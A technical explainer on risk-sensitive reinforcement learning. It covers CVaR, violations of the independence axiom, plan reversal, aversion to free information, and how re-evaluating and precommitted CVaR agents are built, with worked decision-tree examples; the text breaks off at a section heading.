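# Time-inconsistency and information gathering in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

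## Risk measures, sequential decisions and the prediction from decision theory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Most agents aim for the highest average reward. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the agent's objective gives bad outcomes extra weight. For example, an engineer might train an agent to maximize the average reward over its worst 10% of outcomes and ignore the other 90%.

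Economists and philosophers studied objectives of this kind as theories of human choice long before anyone trained a machine on them. They found that a person who ranks gambles this way can plan a sequence of decisions and later abandon the plan, even after learning only things the plan had already allowed for. The same person can also have reason to refuse free, relevant information. Whether a trained agent does either depends on how its designers build in the attitude to risk, which varies considerably among common designs.

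### Policies and returns

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment produces a numerical reward and a new state. The reward and new state may be random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) gives the usual formula, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, the return is the plain total.

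Chance affects outcomes, so a single policy produces a distribution of returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest mean return, and under that objective the best action typically depends only on the current state. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, point out that under other objectives the best action may also depend on what has happened so far.

An engineer may want to optimize something other than the mean outcome when a policy can occasionally do serious harm. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an algorithm that recommends medical treatment. An aggressive plan may have the best outcome for most patients but seriously harm a few, and a doctor may well prefer a gentler plan that is slightly worse for the majority. The mean is a reasonable guide when the same policy runs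 many times and good and bad outcomes cancel out, but a good average does not help a patient who is harmed. Rigter makes a similar point about self-driving cars, since passengers and regulators are unlikely to be reassured that a car typically avoids crashes.

One way to account for risk is to subtract a penalty for variance from the mean return, but Mahajan and Seymour object that this penalises pleasant surprises as much as unpleasant ones. Another is to plan for the worst case, though Rigter notes that this gives up performance nearly everywhere to guard against one highly unlikely event. The most popular compromise is to average the returns at the bad end of the distribution.

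### Value at risk and CVaR

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number. The mean and the minimum are both examples. Higher numbers are better for returns, although much of the finance literature uses losses, for which lower is better. Saying that an agent prefers one policy to another means only that its risk measure gives the first a higher number.

Value at risk (VaR) at level alpha is the alpha-quantile of the return, which is the smallest value z such that the agent gets z or less with probability at least alpha. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level alpha is the mean of the worst fraction alpha of returns. It equals the ordinary mean at alpha = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as alpha falls towards 0.

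An example from Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, shows the difference. A driver owns a car worth $10,000. Each year there is a 92% chance of no accident, a 7.5% chance of a minor one and a 0.5% chance of a major one. The driver can go uninsured or buy one of two insurance policies. The payoffs and means are from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from the definitions at alpha = 0.1.

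| Choice | No accident | Minor | Major | Mean | VaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | −2,500 | −10,000 | −237.50 | 0 | −2,375 |
| $2,000 deductible | −112 | −2,112 | −2,112 | −272 | −112 | −1,712 |
| $100 deductible | −322 | −422 | −422 | −330 | −322 | −402 |

For the uninsured driver, the worst 10% of years contains all the years with a major accident (0.5%), all those with a minor one (7.5%) and a further 2% that are accident-free. The average over that slice, which is the CVaR, is (0.005 × −10,000 + 0.075 × −2,500 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.1 = −2,375. A driver who maximises the mean, or VaR at this level, should skip insurance, while one who maximises CVaR should buy the most expensive cover on offer.

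Many texts define CVaR as the average of the returns below the VaR. That works for continuous distributions. Here it would average over the 8% of years with an accident and give about −2,969, which is wrong, because it leaves out the 2% of quiet years needed to fill the slice. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a form that handles such lumps of probability:

CVaR(Z) = the maximum over b of { b − (1/alpha) × E[(b − Z)⁺] }

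Z stands for the return, E for the mean, and (b − Z)⁺ for the shortfall of Z below a threshold b, or zero if there is none. The formula subtracts 1/alpha times the mean shortfall from b, and uses the b that gives the highest result. In the uninsured case this is b = 0, which gives 0 − 10 × 237.50 = −2,375, while b = −2,500 gives only −2,875. The formula is useful in practice because, once b is fixed, it leaves an ordinary mean, which standard reinforcement learning methods can maximise.

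VaR does not depend on how large the losses are beyond its quantile. When Petrik and Ghavamzadeh raise the cost of a major accident to $1,000,000 and compute both measures at alpha = 0.05, VaR stays at −2,500, while CVaR falls from −3,250 to −102,250. This sensitivity is the reason for using CVaR, but it also makes CVaR less statistically robust. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small amount of probability, placed far enough into the tail, can change CVaR by any amount, while VaR hardly changes. A CVaR agent therefore depends heavily on events that it has rarely or never seen.

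CVaR is both a coherent and a spectral risk measure. A coherent risk measure meets four conditions. If one return is at least as good as another in every case, its value is at least as high. Adding a sure amount c to a return raises its value by exactly c, and multiplying a return by a positive constant multiplies its value by the same constant. Finally, the measure never penalizes diversification, a condition that VaR fails. In Moghimi and Ku's usage, a risk measure is spectral if it is a weighted average of the return's quantiles, with weights that never increase from the worst quantile to the best. This is equivalent to a weighted average of CVaRs at several risk levels.

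### The independence axiom

Decision theorists have a rival way of handling risk, expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns a utility to each final outcome and ranks gambles by their mean utility. The shape of the utility function determines the agent's risk aversion. In a famous argument for this approach, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms ranks them as if by expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) lists four axioms: completeness (any two lotteries are comparable), transitivity, a continuity condition, and independence, which is the one that matters for CVaR.

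Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change the preference between them. For any lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃ and any probability p greater than zero, L₁ is at least as good as L₂ if and only if "L₁ with probability p, otherwise L₃" is at least as good as "L₂ with probability p, otherwise L₃". The axiom is appealing because the choice between L₁ and L₂ only matters if L₃ does not come up, and in that case L₃ is irrelevant.

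CVaR violates the axiom, as the driver example shows. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the driver takes a job abroad this year, in which case the car stays in the garage and the driver pays nothing, not even the premium. With the remaining 10% probability, the year goes as before. No outcome in the driving year is better than zero, so the worst 10% of the new distribution is the driving year, and CVaR at 0.1 is the mean of that year. The CVaR is now −237.50 without insurance and −330 with the $100 deductible. The driver preferred the insurance by a wide margin before, but adding a 90% chance of the same outcome to both options reverses that preference.

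CVaR preferences still follow consistent rules. In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) replaced independence for mixtures of probabilities, where one draws lots between two lotteries, with independence for mixtures of payments, where one combines the amounts the two lotteries pay. The result is a complete alternative to expected utility. Gagne and Dayan note that spectral risk measures, including CVaR, belong to this dual theory and so have a full set of rationality axioms of their own. A CVaR agent is therefore consistent when it makes a single choice, but difficulties arise once it has to make a second.

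### Dropping the plan, and preferring not to know

Time consistency means that a plan judged best now is still judged best when its later steps are due. The driver in the earlier example ranks options by CVaR at 0.1 and plans in January, before hearing about the job. The best plan is to go uninsured if the job falls through. Suppose the job falls through in February, and the driver then applies CVaR at 0.1 to the year ahead. Going uninsured now scores −2,375 and the policy with the $100 deductible scores −402, so the driver buys the policy, abandoning the January plan even though it already covered this case. Gagne and Dayan found the same pattern in a two-stage decision tree built for CVaR agents.

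Shapiro and Li point out that whether a later step is "still judged best" depends on the risk measure used at that later date. The driver's January plan is no longer best in February because the driver uses the same CVaR in both months. Under a suitably different measure in February, it would still have been best. Some papers define time consistency for evaluations instead of plans. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) requires that if two streams have the same cost today, and one will be assessed tomorrow as no riskier than the other in every case, then it must also be assessed as no riskier today. Under a few further conditions, only risk measures that are computed backwards one step at a time can satisfy this requirement. The two definitions are related, since inconsistent evaluations can lead to inconsistent choices, but the definition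 for plans is the one that matters for an agent's behaviour.

Free information is a signal that arrives before a choice, costs nothing and changes nothing else. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, spells out the last condition: the signal must not affect the chooser's needs or desires, and must change beliefs only through its content. This excludes cases where people avoid medical tests from fear or leave letters unopened to escape responsibility. An expected-utility maximiser never has reason to refuse free information. The textbook explanation, repeated in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), is that someone who can ignore a signal cannot be worse off for having received it.

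Learning more before choosing can leave the driver worse off. Suppose the driver must choose insurance in January, and a phone call beforehand would reveal whether the job has come through. Without the call, the driver goes uninsured, with a CVaR of −237.50. With the call, the driver will buy the policy with the $100 deductible if the job has fallen through, and that course of action has a CVaR of −330 when evaluated from the start. The driver therefore prefers not to answer the phone. Planning to ignore the news does not help, because a driver who reevaluates the choice after bad news will buy the insurance anyway.

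Decision theory predicts that an agent whose preferences violate the independence axiom may abandon its own plan and may prefer not to receive information. Wakker argued that any violation of the axiom makes such a refusal of information possible. On abandoned plans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1988 result by Peter Hammond that those who do not maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or "non-consequentialist", which means roughly that their later choices depend on something besides what can still happen. Some defenders of rivals to expected utility theory deny that the argument applies to their theory, while others accept it and hold that one of the two alternatives is harmless.

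### Do trained agents inherit the problem?

All of this applies to an agent that ranks its options at every decision point. A trained agent usually runs a learned policy that maps states to actions, and the risk measure may have been used only during training. If the driver had given the January plan to a machine that simply executes it, the plan would not have changed in February.

Some agents closely resemble that machine. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) includes a neural network trained to offset the risk of a financial position. Training computes the CVaR of the total cost over the whole episode and adjusts the network to improve that single figure. The paper treats the result as a "precommitment" strategy, a plan fixed in advance.

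Other agents do rank their actions at each step. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the full distribution of returns that follows each action. A natural rule is to pick the action whose distribution has the best CVaR, then do the same in the next state, but this builds the driver's February mistake into the algorithm. Moghimi and Ku, building on work by Lim and Malik, warn that the resulting policies are optimal neither for the CVaR of the whole return nor for any step-by-step alternative.

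Training on the whole return does not remove time-inconsistency. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (2025) describes its learning problem as time-inconsistent, since the policy that is best now may not be best later, and addresses this by adding a record of past costs to the state. Standard algorithms work backwards from the end and assume that the best continuation from a state is the same however the agent got there. When that assumption fails, the algorithm can miss the best plan, even though the trained agent would have followed that plan to the end. Decision theory therefore bears on both how trained agents behave and what their designers can compute.

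Much therefore hangs on whether the risk measure is static, applied once to the return of the whole episode, or dynamic, with a fresh assessment at each step. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) names ease of interpretation as a main attraction of static measures. Four designs cover most of the ground:

- The re-evaluating agent applies the same risk measure afresh, at every step, to the return still to come.
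- The committed agent carries out the policy that was best by the static risk measure at the start.
- The nested agent applies a one-step risk measure to the risk value of the next step, and so on back to the start.
- The exponential-utility agent maximises expected utility with an exponential utility function, and so keeps the independence axiom.

For CVaR, Gagne and Dayan call the re-evaluating, committed and nested versions "fixed", "precommitted" and "nested"; *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes the same three. At alpha = 1 all three maximise the mean, and as alpha approaches 0 all three guard against the worst case. Gagne and Dayan point out that both extremes are time-consistent, so the choice of design matters only at the risk levels in between, where engineers want to work.

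## Applying the same risk measure afresh at every step

Of the four designs, the re-evaluating agent is the easiest to build, because distributional reinforcement learning already gives it everything it needs.

### From return distributions to risk-averse actions

A distributional agent estimates the distribution of returns, not only the mean, for each action in each state. The return after an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so the estimates for successive steps must be consistent. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to its discounted return distribution for the next action, and corrects its estimate for the action it took toward the result.

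Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network that takes a state and a number tau between 0 and 1, and outputs the tau-quantile of the return for each action. At tau = 0.5 this is the median, and at tau = 0.05 the return falls below it about one time in twenty. Averaging the outputs over values of tau drawn evenly between 0 and 1 gives the mean return, while drawing tau only between 0 and alpha gives the CVaR at alpha. The agent averages the outputs for 32 draws of tau and takes the action with the highest average, so an engineer can make it risk-averse just by narrowing the range of the draws.

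Dabney and colleagues tried several such settings on six Atari video games. With CVaR at alpha = 0.1, the agent did much better than the risk-neutral version on *Asterix* and *Assault* and somewhat worse on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. They had no firm explanation but suggested that caution may keep a player alive longer, which earns more points in many games. The scores were averages, so the experiment did not measure whether the agent achieved a good CVaR. Dabney and colleagues also left open whether learning converges under a risk-sensitive rule.

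Other researchers used the method anyway. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, combined a rule of this kind with a new exploration method. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same narrowed sampling to a distribution of costs, where the upper tail is the bad one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), sampling quantiles this way produces policies that maximise the chosen risk measure. That is true when an agent makes a single choice, but not in general when it makes more than one.

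### The case for starting afresh

The re-evaluating agent needs no memory. The reward it collected before reaching a state is already certain, so counting it would change every action's CVaR by the same amount and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The policy can therefore map states to actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the standard methods still apply.

Applying the risk measure afresh at every step can also be defended on principle. Suppose a first treatment cures 90% of patients, and the remaining 10% must choose between a mild second treatment and an aggressive one that helps most of them and badly harms a few. A hospital that wants the best average outcome for its worst-off 10% will favour the aggressive treatment if its average is better, because every patient who reaches the second choice belongs to that 10%. But a patient whose first treatment has failed may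 want protection against the worst of what can still happen. The re-evaluating agent chooses as this patient would, ignoring good and bad outcomes that were once possible but did not happen.

The design has limited support as a description of people. Gagne and Dayan fitted a model of this type to the choices of 792 volunteers in a task with two decisions per trial. After a penalty for its extra parameters, the model described 40.2% of them better than one based on means, and many of these people behaved as if alpha were below 0.2. However, the task is too simple to distinguish the committed and nested versions of CVaR, which gave equivalent results. The experiment is evidence that some people weight bad outcomes heavily, but it doesn't show whether they re-evaluate at each step.

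### The two-stage example

To distinguish the designs, Gagne and Dayan built a small decision tree, with alpha = 0.1 throughout. The agent starts in state A. Going left ends the episode with a certain return of −4. Going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to state B with probability 0.1. At B, going right gives a certain reward of 0, and going left gives −2 with probability 0.1 or 1 with probability 0.9.

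There are three plans. The means in the table follow from the same probabilities.

| Plan | Possible returns, seen from A | Mean | CVaR at A | CVaR at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at A | −4 for certain | −4 | −4 | not reached |
| Right at A, right at B | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right at A, left at B | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 1.87 | 0.7 | −2 |

The worst 10% of episodes from A are exactly the ones that pass through B. If the agent plans to go right at B, they all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it plans to go left, the worst 10% consists of the 1% of episodes that return −2 and the 9% that return 1, so the CVaR is (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7. The best plan at A is therefore to go right, then left.

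Suppose the agent goes right and lands in B, where it applies CVaR at 0.1 to the remaining return. In the worst 10% of cases, going left from B yields −2, so left scores −2 and right scores 0. The agent therefore goes right, abandoning the plan it preferred a moment earlier, as the driver did in February.

Measured from the start, the policy that the agent follows has a CVaR of 0, although another available policy has a CVaR of 0.7. Its mean is also slightly lower, but its worst outcome is 0 instead of −2. The agent has become much more cautious even though its nominal risk level is still 0.1, because the worst 10% of outcomes after B are the worst 1% of outcomes after A. An agent that cared only about the worst 1% of episodes from the start would have planned to go right at B.

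By the same arithmetic, the plan to go left at B is best from A whenever alpha is above 0.03, but going right is best at B whenever alpha is below 0.3. The re-evaluating agent therefore reverses its plan for any alpha between these values.

*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) uses essentially the same choice, written in costs instead of rewards, to argue against static risk measures. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) also holds that optimising a static risk measure leads to time-inconsistent solutions. But as with the driver's January plan, the reversal happens only if the agent recomputes the CVaR and acts on the new figure.

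### Why the preference reverses

The agent's change of mind at B violates the independence axiom. Let L₁ be the gamble on the left at B, L₂ the sure 0 on the right, and L₃ the sure 2 that the agent gets if it never reaches B. At B the agent prefers L₂ to L₁. At A it prefers "L₁ with probability 0.1, otherwise L₃" to "L₂ with probability 0.1, otherwise L₃". The axiom requires the two preferences to agree.

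An agent that maximises expected utility cannot behave like this, whatever its utility function u. From A, the difference in expected utility between planning left and planning right at B is

0.1 × [0.1 × u(−2) + 0.9 × u(1) − u(0)].

The term for the outcome 2 appears in both plans and cancels. The expression left in the square brackets is the difference the agent will compute at B. Multiplying it by 0.1 makes it smaller but doesn't change its sign, so the agent has the same preference at A and at B, although a cautious agent may prefer right and a bold one left.

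This cancellation does not happen with CVaR, because an outcome's weight depends on the total probability of worse outcomes in the whole distribution. At A, the outcomes −2 and 1 together make up the worst 10% and get weights of 0.1 and 0.9. At B, −2 alone makes up the worst 10%, so 1 gets no weight. The weights change because the better outcome, 2, is no longer possible at B, so the worst 10% is taken from −2 and 1 alone.

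Dabney and colleagues knew that CVaR violates this axiom. They cited Yaari's dual theory and presented the choice between it and expected utility as a question of whether preferences should survive the mixing of probabilities or of payments. That is a fair summary for a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, surviving the mixing of probabilities matters more, because every random transition in a Markov decision process mixes the lotteries that follow it. An agent that works backwards from the end of an episode relies on the preference at B surviving that mixing.

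### Foreseeing the change of mind

The value an agent assigns to going right at A depends on what it assumes about its later choice at B. A naive agent assumes it will carry out whichever plan looks best now, so it values going right at A at 0.7. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will actually go right at B, so it values going right at A at 0.

In the tree as it stands, this makes no difference to behaviour, because both figures are higher than −4. Suppose instead that going left at A gave a certain 0.5. The naive agent would still go right, expecting 0.7, but would change its plan at B and end up following a policy worth 0. The sophisticated agent would go left, because it knows it would abandon the plan worth 0.7 once it reached B.

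The two also value commitment differently. In the original tree, a sophisticated agent at A would give up any sure amount below 0.7 to remove the option of going right at B. A naive agent would give up nothing, since it already expects to go left.

The agent of Dabney and colleagues is sophisticated because of how it is trained. When it updates its estimate for an action, it assumes that its next action will be the one with the best CVaR in the next state, which is the action it would really take. Once the estimates have settled, the learned distribution for going right at A is therefore 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its CVaR is 0, the same as the sophisticated agent's figure.

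An engineer might take a small shortcut and train the network to maximise the mean, switching to CVaR only when the agent acts. This would produce a naive agent instead. Going left at B has a mean of 0.7, so during training the agent would learn the distribution that results from going left there. At A it would calculate a CVaR of 0.7, but at B it would apply CVaR and go right. The learned distributions would be accurate for a different policy from the one the agent follows.

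### Equilibrium policies

Game theory describes a sophisticated agent precisely by treating the agent at each time step as a separate player, who controls only the action at that step and judges outcomes from there. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, at every point the game could reach, the player there cannot do better by changing its own action while the later players keep to theirs. In the two-stage example, the player at B goes right because 0 is better than −2. The player at A takes that as given and also goes right, because 0 is better than −4. Neither player gains by deviating, so the agent follows the plan to the end.

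Finding such a policy in a problem with many steps raises two difficulties, which Lesmana and Pun (2021) set out to solve in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*. One is that a policy's value at one time no longer follows naturally from its values at later times. An agent that maximises the mean can compute the value of going right at A as 0.9 × 2 plus 0.1 times the value at B. With CVaR, the plan to go left at B has a value of −2 at B, but the same sum does not give the plan's value at A, which is 0.7, so the agent needs the full distribution of returns to compute it.

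These problems also break Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that every later part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Standard policy iteration relies on this principle. It repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to any action that looks better. When the objective is the mean, each switch leaves the whole policy at least as good as before. But if the method starts from the plan "right, then left" in the tree, it will switch the action at B to right, because right looks better there, and the CVaR at A will fall from 0.7 to 0.

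Lesmana and Pun propose an algorithm called backward policy iteration. Working backwards means settling the last decision first, then the one before it, so that each player responds to later choices that are already fixed. The algorithm aims for an equilibrium, in which the drop at A is no longer an error because the player at A cannot control the action at B. Lesmana and Pun adapted standard simulation methods to derive two training algorithms, and examined both on a portfolio problem in which the investor wants a high mean and a low variance. That objective is time-inconsistent for a related reason. Variance measured at the start includes the spread between the average results of different later states, but an investor who has already reached one of those states no longer counts that spread.

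An equilibrium guarantees that the agent will do what it planned, but not that the plan is good by the standard the agent had at the start. There may also be more than one equilibrium. At exactly alpha = 0.3, the player at B is indifferent between left and right, so both choices are part of an equilibrium. The player at A is not indifferent, because the plan to go left at B has a CVaR of about 1.57 from A and the plan to go right has one of about 1.33. The agent's plan then depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

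### What step-by-step algorithms optimise

In a finite tree like this one, greedy CVaR with well-trained distributions amounts to the same backward calculation. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how far the result can be from the policy with the best CVaR over the whole episode. The paper considers distortion risk measures, which reweight the quantiles of the return and include CVaR. According to its theorem, repeating the step-by-step update does not in general find the best policy for the whole episode, and need not converge to that policy's risk value, unless the measure is the mean or a simple rescaling of it. The theorem does not cover the exponential-utility agent, because the entropic risk measure is not a distortion measure.

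Their counterexample has two decisions in a row. Each time, the agent can take a sure −5 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The objective is CVaR at level 0.1. A step-by-step algorithm settles the second decision first. The gamble has a CVaR of −10 there, so the algorithm chooses the sure −5. Given that choice, gambling at the first decision has a CVaR of −15 and playing safe has −10, so the algorithm plays safe again and the agent always receives a total of −10.

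If the agent had gambled twice, it would have received 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The CVaR of that policy is (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79. (Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, which leaves out the division by 0.1.) The agent instead accepts a certain loss of 10, which is 89 points worse under its own objective, although it could have received at least 90 in 99 episodes out of 100.

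This is a stronger objection than the one from the two-stage example, where the agent gave up a little CVaR and a little mean for a better worst case. Here, the agent gives up far more to improve the worst case from −20 to −10. Because the gambles are independent, bad luck in one is usually offset by good luck in the other, but an agent that considers only the tail of what remains never benefits from this.

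Zhou and colleagues found the same behaviour in trained agents. In a small grid where some cells always give a reward of 20 and others give 100 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, an agent using the method of Dabney and colleagues settled on the cells that always give 20. In a simplified case with alpha = 0.1, a single risky cell has a CVaR of 0, because it gives nothing a quarter of the time. Three risky cells together have a CVaR of about 84, against 60 for three safe ones, because all three give nothing only about 1.6% of the time. The step-by-step agent considers the last cell on its own, chooses the safe one, and then does the same for each earlier step. Zhou and colleagues' alternative, which estimates the return of the whole episode given everything that has happened so far, found a route with a much higher CVaR.

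They also added random penalties to Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. When the penalties were large, the step-by-step agent could hardly learn to finish the task and did much worse than their method. The gap narrowed when the penalties were small. Zhou and colleagues designed both environments to expose the fault, so the results confirm how the fault works but provide little evidence of how often it matters in practice.

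In both examples, the update rule steers the agent away from the best policy, even though a mapping from states to actions could represent that policy. Zhou and colleagues partly blame the lack of memory, but in their own counterexample the best policy is to gamble in both states, which requires no memory. The best plan in the two-stage example needs none either, since there is only one way to reach B.

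In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik proved the result behind Moghimi and Ku's warning. They showed that the greedy rule can produce a policy that is optimal for neither the CVaR of the whole episode nor the nested risk measure, even when the best policy needs no memory. Re-evaluation therefore can't be defended by saying that the agent is optimising the nested risk measure, the obvious alternative objective.

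Their proof uses two small problems, illustrated here with alpha = 0.2 and a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. In one problem, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.01 and a risky branch that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to the gamble. The branch pays nothing only 9% of the time, so its CVaR is 0.55 and the greedy agent takes it. Under the nested measure, the gamble is worth 0, so the branch has a 30% chance of leading to something worth 0 and is itself worth 0. A nested agent would therefore take the sure 0.01, which shows that the greedy agent is not a nested agent.

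In the other problem, the agent gets 1 with probability 0.7, and otherwise reaches a state where it chooses between the gamble and a sure 0.01. The greedy agent takes the 0.01, so its whole policy has a CVaR of 0.01, while always gambling would have given a CVaR of 0.55. The greedy agent is therefore not a committed agent either.

Lim and Malik's correction is now well known among specialists, and *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) repeats it as background. Each choice the re-evaluating agent makes maximises CVaR at the stated alpha, but an engineer who sets alpha to 0.1 cannot conclude that the agent does well in its worst 10% of episodes, or in any other fixed fraction of them. The argument from the patient's point of view still holds, since someone who cares only about the future from each point onward has no reason to mind that the choices may not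 optimise CVaR over the whole episode. That argument is harder to defend for a machine that runs the same episode thousands of times on its owner's behalf.

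## Committing at the start and remembering the reward so far

An engineer who wants a good average over the worst 10% of whole episodes needs the committed agent, which picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. In the two-stage example, that agent goes right at A and left at B, for a CVaR of 0.7. A machine can easily stick to a plan, but finding the best one is harder. Working backwards from the last decision with CVaR gives the re-evaluating agent's plan instead. Comparing every plan works when there are only three, but the number of plans grows rapidly as episodes get longer.

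### From a tail to a threshold

The solution starts from the formula for CVaR given earlier, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR(Z) = the maximum over b of { b − (1/alpha) × E[(b − Z)⁺] }

This formula gives the average of the tail because the best choice of b is the value at risk. Raising b slightly raises the first term by the same amount. It also raises the shortfall by that amount, but only in episodes that return less than b, so the penalty grows by that amount times the share of such episodes divided by alpha. The total therefore rises until a fraction alpha of episodes falls below b, which is where b equals the value at risk. The penalty is then the average shortfall of the worst fraction alpha of episodes, and subtracting it from b leaves the average return of those episodes.

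The committed agent maximises this quantity over both policies and b. The order of the two maximisations makes no difference, so the agent can fix b, find the best policy for it, and repeat for other values of b. *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) describes this as an inner search over policies and an outer search over b, which it calls the "tail risk budget".

For a fixed b, the best policy has the smallest mean shortfall below b. The inner search is therefore an expected-utility problem, where the utility rises one for one with the return up to b and stays flat above it.

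With b fixed, the agent maximizes an expected utility, which obeys the independence axiom, so it ranks left and right at B the same way whether it is at A or at B. This consistency is also relevant to free information. CVaR violates the axiom only because the best b depends on the whole distribution, including branches that the agent later learns did not occur.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

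The remaining obstacle is that ordinary dynamic programming adds up rewards one step at a time, but the shortfall depends on their total. An agent that can get 1 more from its current state needs to know how much it has already collected to tell whether this will bring the total up to b.

Bäuerle and Ott solved this problem in 2011 by adding the reward so far to the state. It is convenient to store it as the gap y, which is b minus the reward so far, or how much more the agent needs to reach the threshold. The procedure has four steps:

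1. Start the episode with y = b.
2. After each reward r, replace y with y − r.
3. At the end, give the agent a score of −y if y is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. Work backwards from these final scores to find the best action for every combination of state and gap.

The result covers every possible starting gap, so it contains the best policy for every b. The outer search then only has to pick the b that maximizes b − (1/alpha) × (mean shortfall).

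*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes the added variable as a sufficient statistic for CVaR, meaning that an agent that knows only its current state and its gap can do as well as one that remembers everything that has happened. Other methods add the current risk level instead, with less success.

In the two-stage example, take b = 1 and suppose the agent goes right at A. With probability 0.9 it collects 2 and has no shortfall. With probability 0.1 it arrives at B with nothing, still needing 1. If it then goes left, it gets 1 with probability 0.9, which leaves no shortfall, and −2 with probability 0.1, which leaves it 3 short, so the mean shortfall is 0.3. If it goes right, it gets 0 and is 1 short for certain. Left has the smaller mean shortfall, so the agent keeps to its plan. From A, the mean shortfall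 is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the formula gives 1 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.7.

The outer search repeats the calculation for other thresholds:

| b | Mean shortfall at B, going left | Mean shortfall at B, going right | Better action at B | b − 10 × (mean shortfall from A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | right | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | left | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | left | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2 | left | 0.7 |
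| 3 | 2.3 | 3 | left | −8.3 |

Every b from 1 to 2 gives 0.7, and every other b does worse. The committed agent keeps the b it chose at A. The re-evaluating agent searches for the best b again at B and arrives at 0. A sure 0 already meets that threshold, so the agent changes its plan and goes right.

In the tree, the agent doesn't need a memory because there is only one way to reach B. It does need one if the reward of 2 also leads to B instead of ending the episode. An agent that goes right at A then always reaches B, holding 2 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. With b = 1, an agent that holds 2 should go right, because going left could lose it 2 and leave it 1 below b. An agent that holds nothing should go left, as before. The best policy therefore takes different actions at B, depending on its reward so far. It returns 2, 1 and −2 with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, so its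 CVaR is again 0.7.

### Discounting

Discounting later rewards changes how the agent updates the gap. If the gap is y and the agent receives r, it still needs y − r, measured in the current step's units. With a discount factor of γ, a unit of reward at the next step is worth only γ of those units, so the new gap is (y − r)/γ. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 1 grows to 1.11 after one step without reward and to about 2.87 after ten.

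In a long episode, the gap can grow without limit. Muni and colleagues prove that the agent can cap it, in either direction, at the largest total that future rewards could reach, without doing any worse. If the agent is short by more than it could still collect, every outcome is a shortfall, so it maximises its mean return. If it has a surplus larger than anything it could still lose, no action can produce a shortfall, so all actions are equally good under the objective.

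Discounting can also make an agent time-inconsistent even without risk. Many people would take $1 now over $1.10 a little later, but would choose the $1.10 if both payments were a year further off. Hyperbolic discounting, which can for example give a reward at time t the weight 1/(1 + t), can produce this reversal, but a constant γ cannot. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, handle such cases by dividing the gap by each step's own discount factor, which with these weights rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. The policy must then depend on the time as well as the state and the gap. Their backward calculation also requires a known, finite number of steps.

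### When most episodes carry no signal

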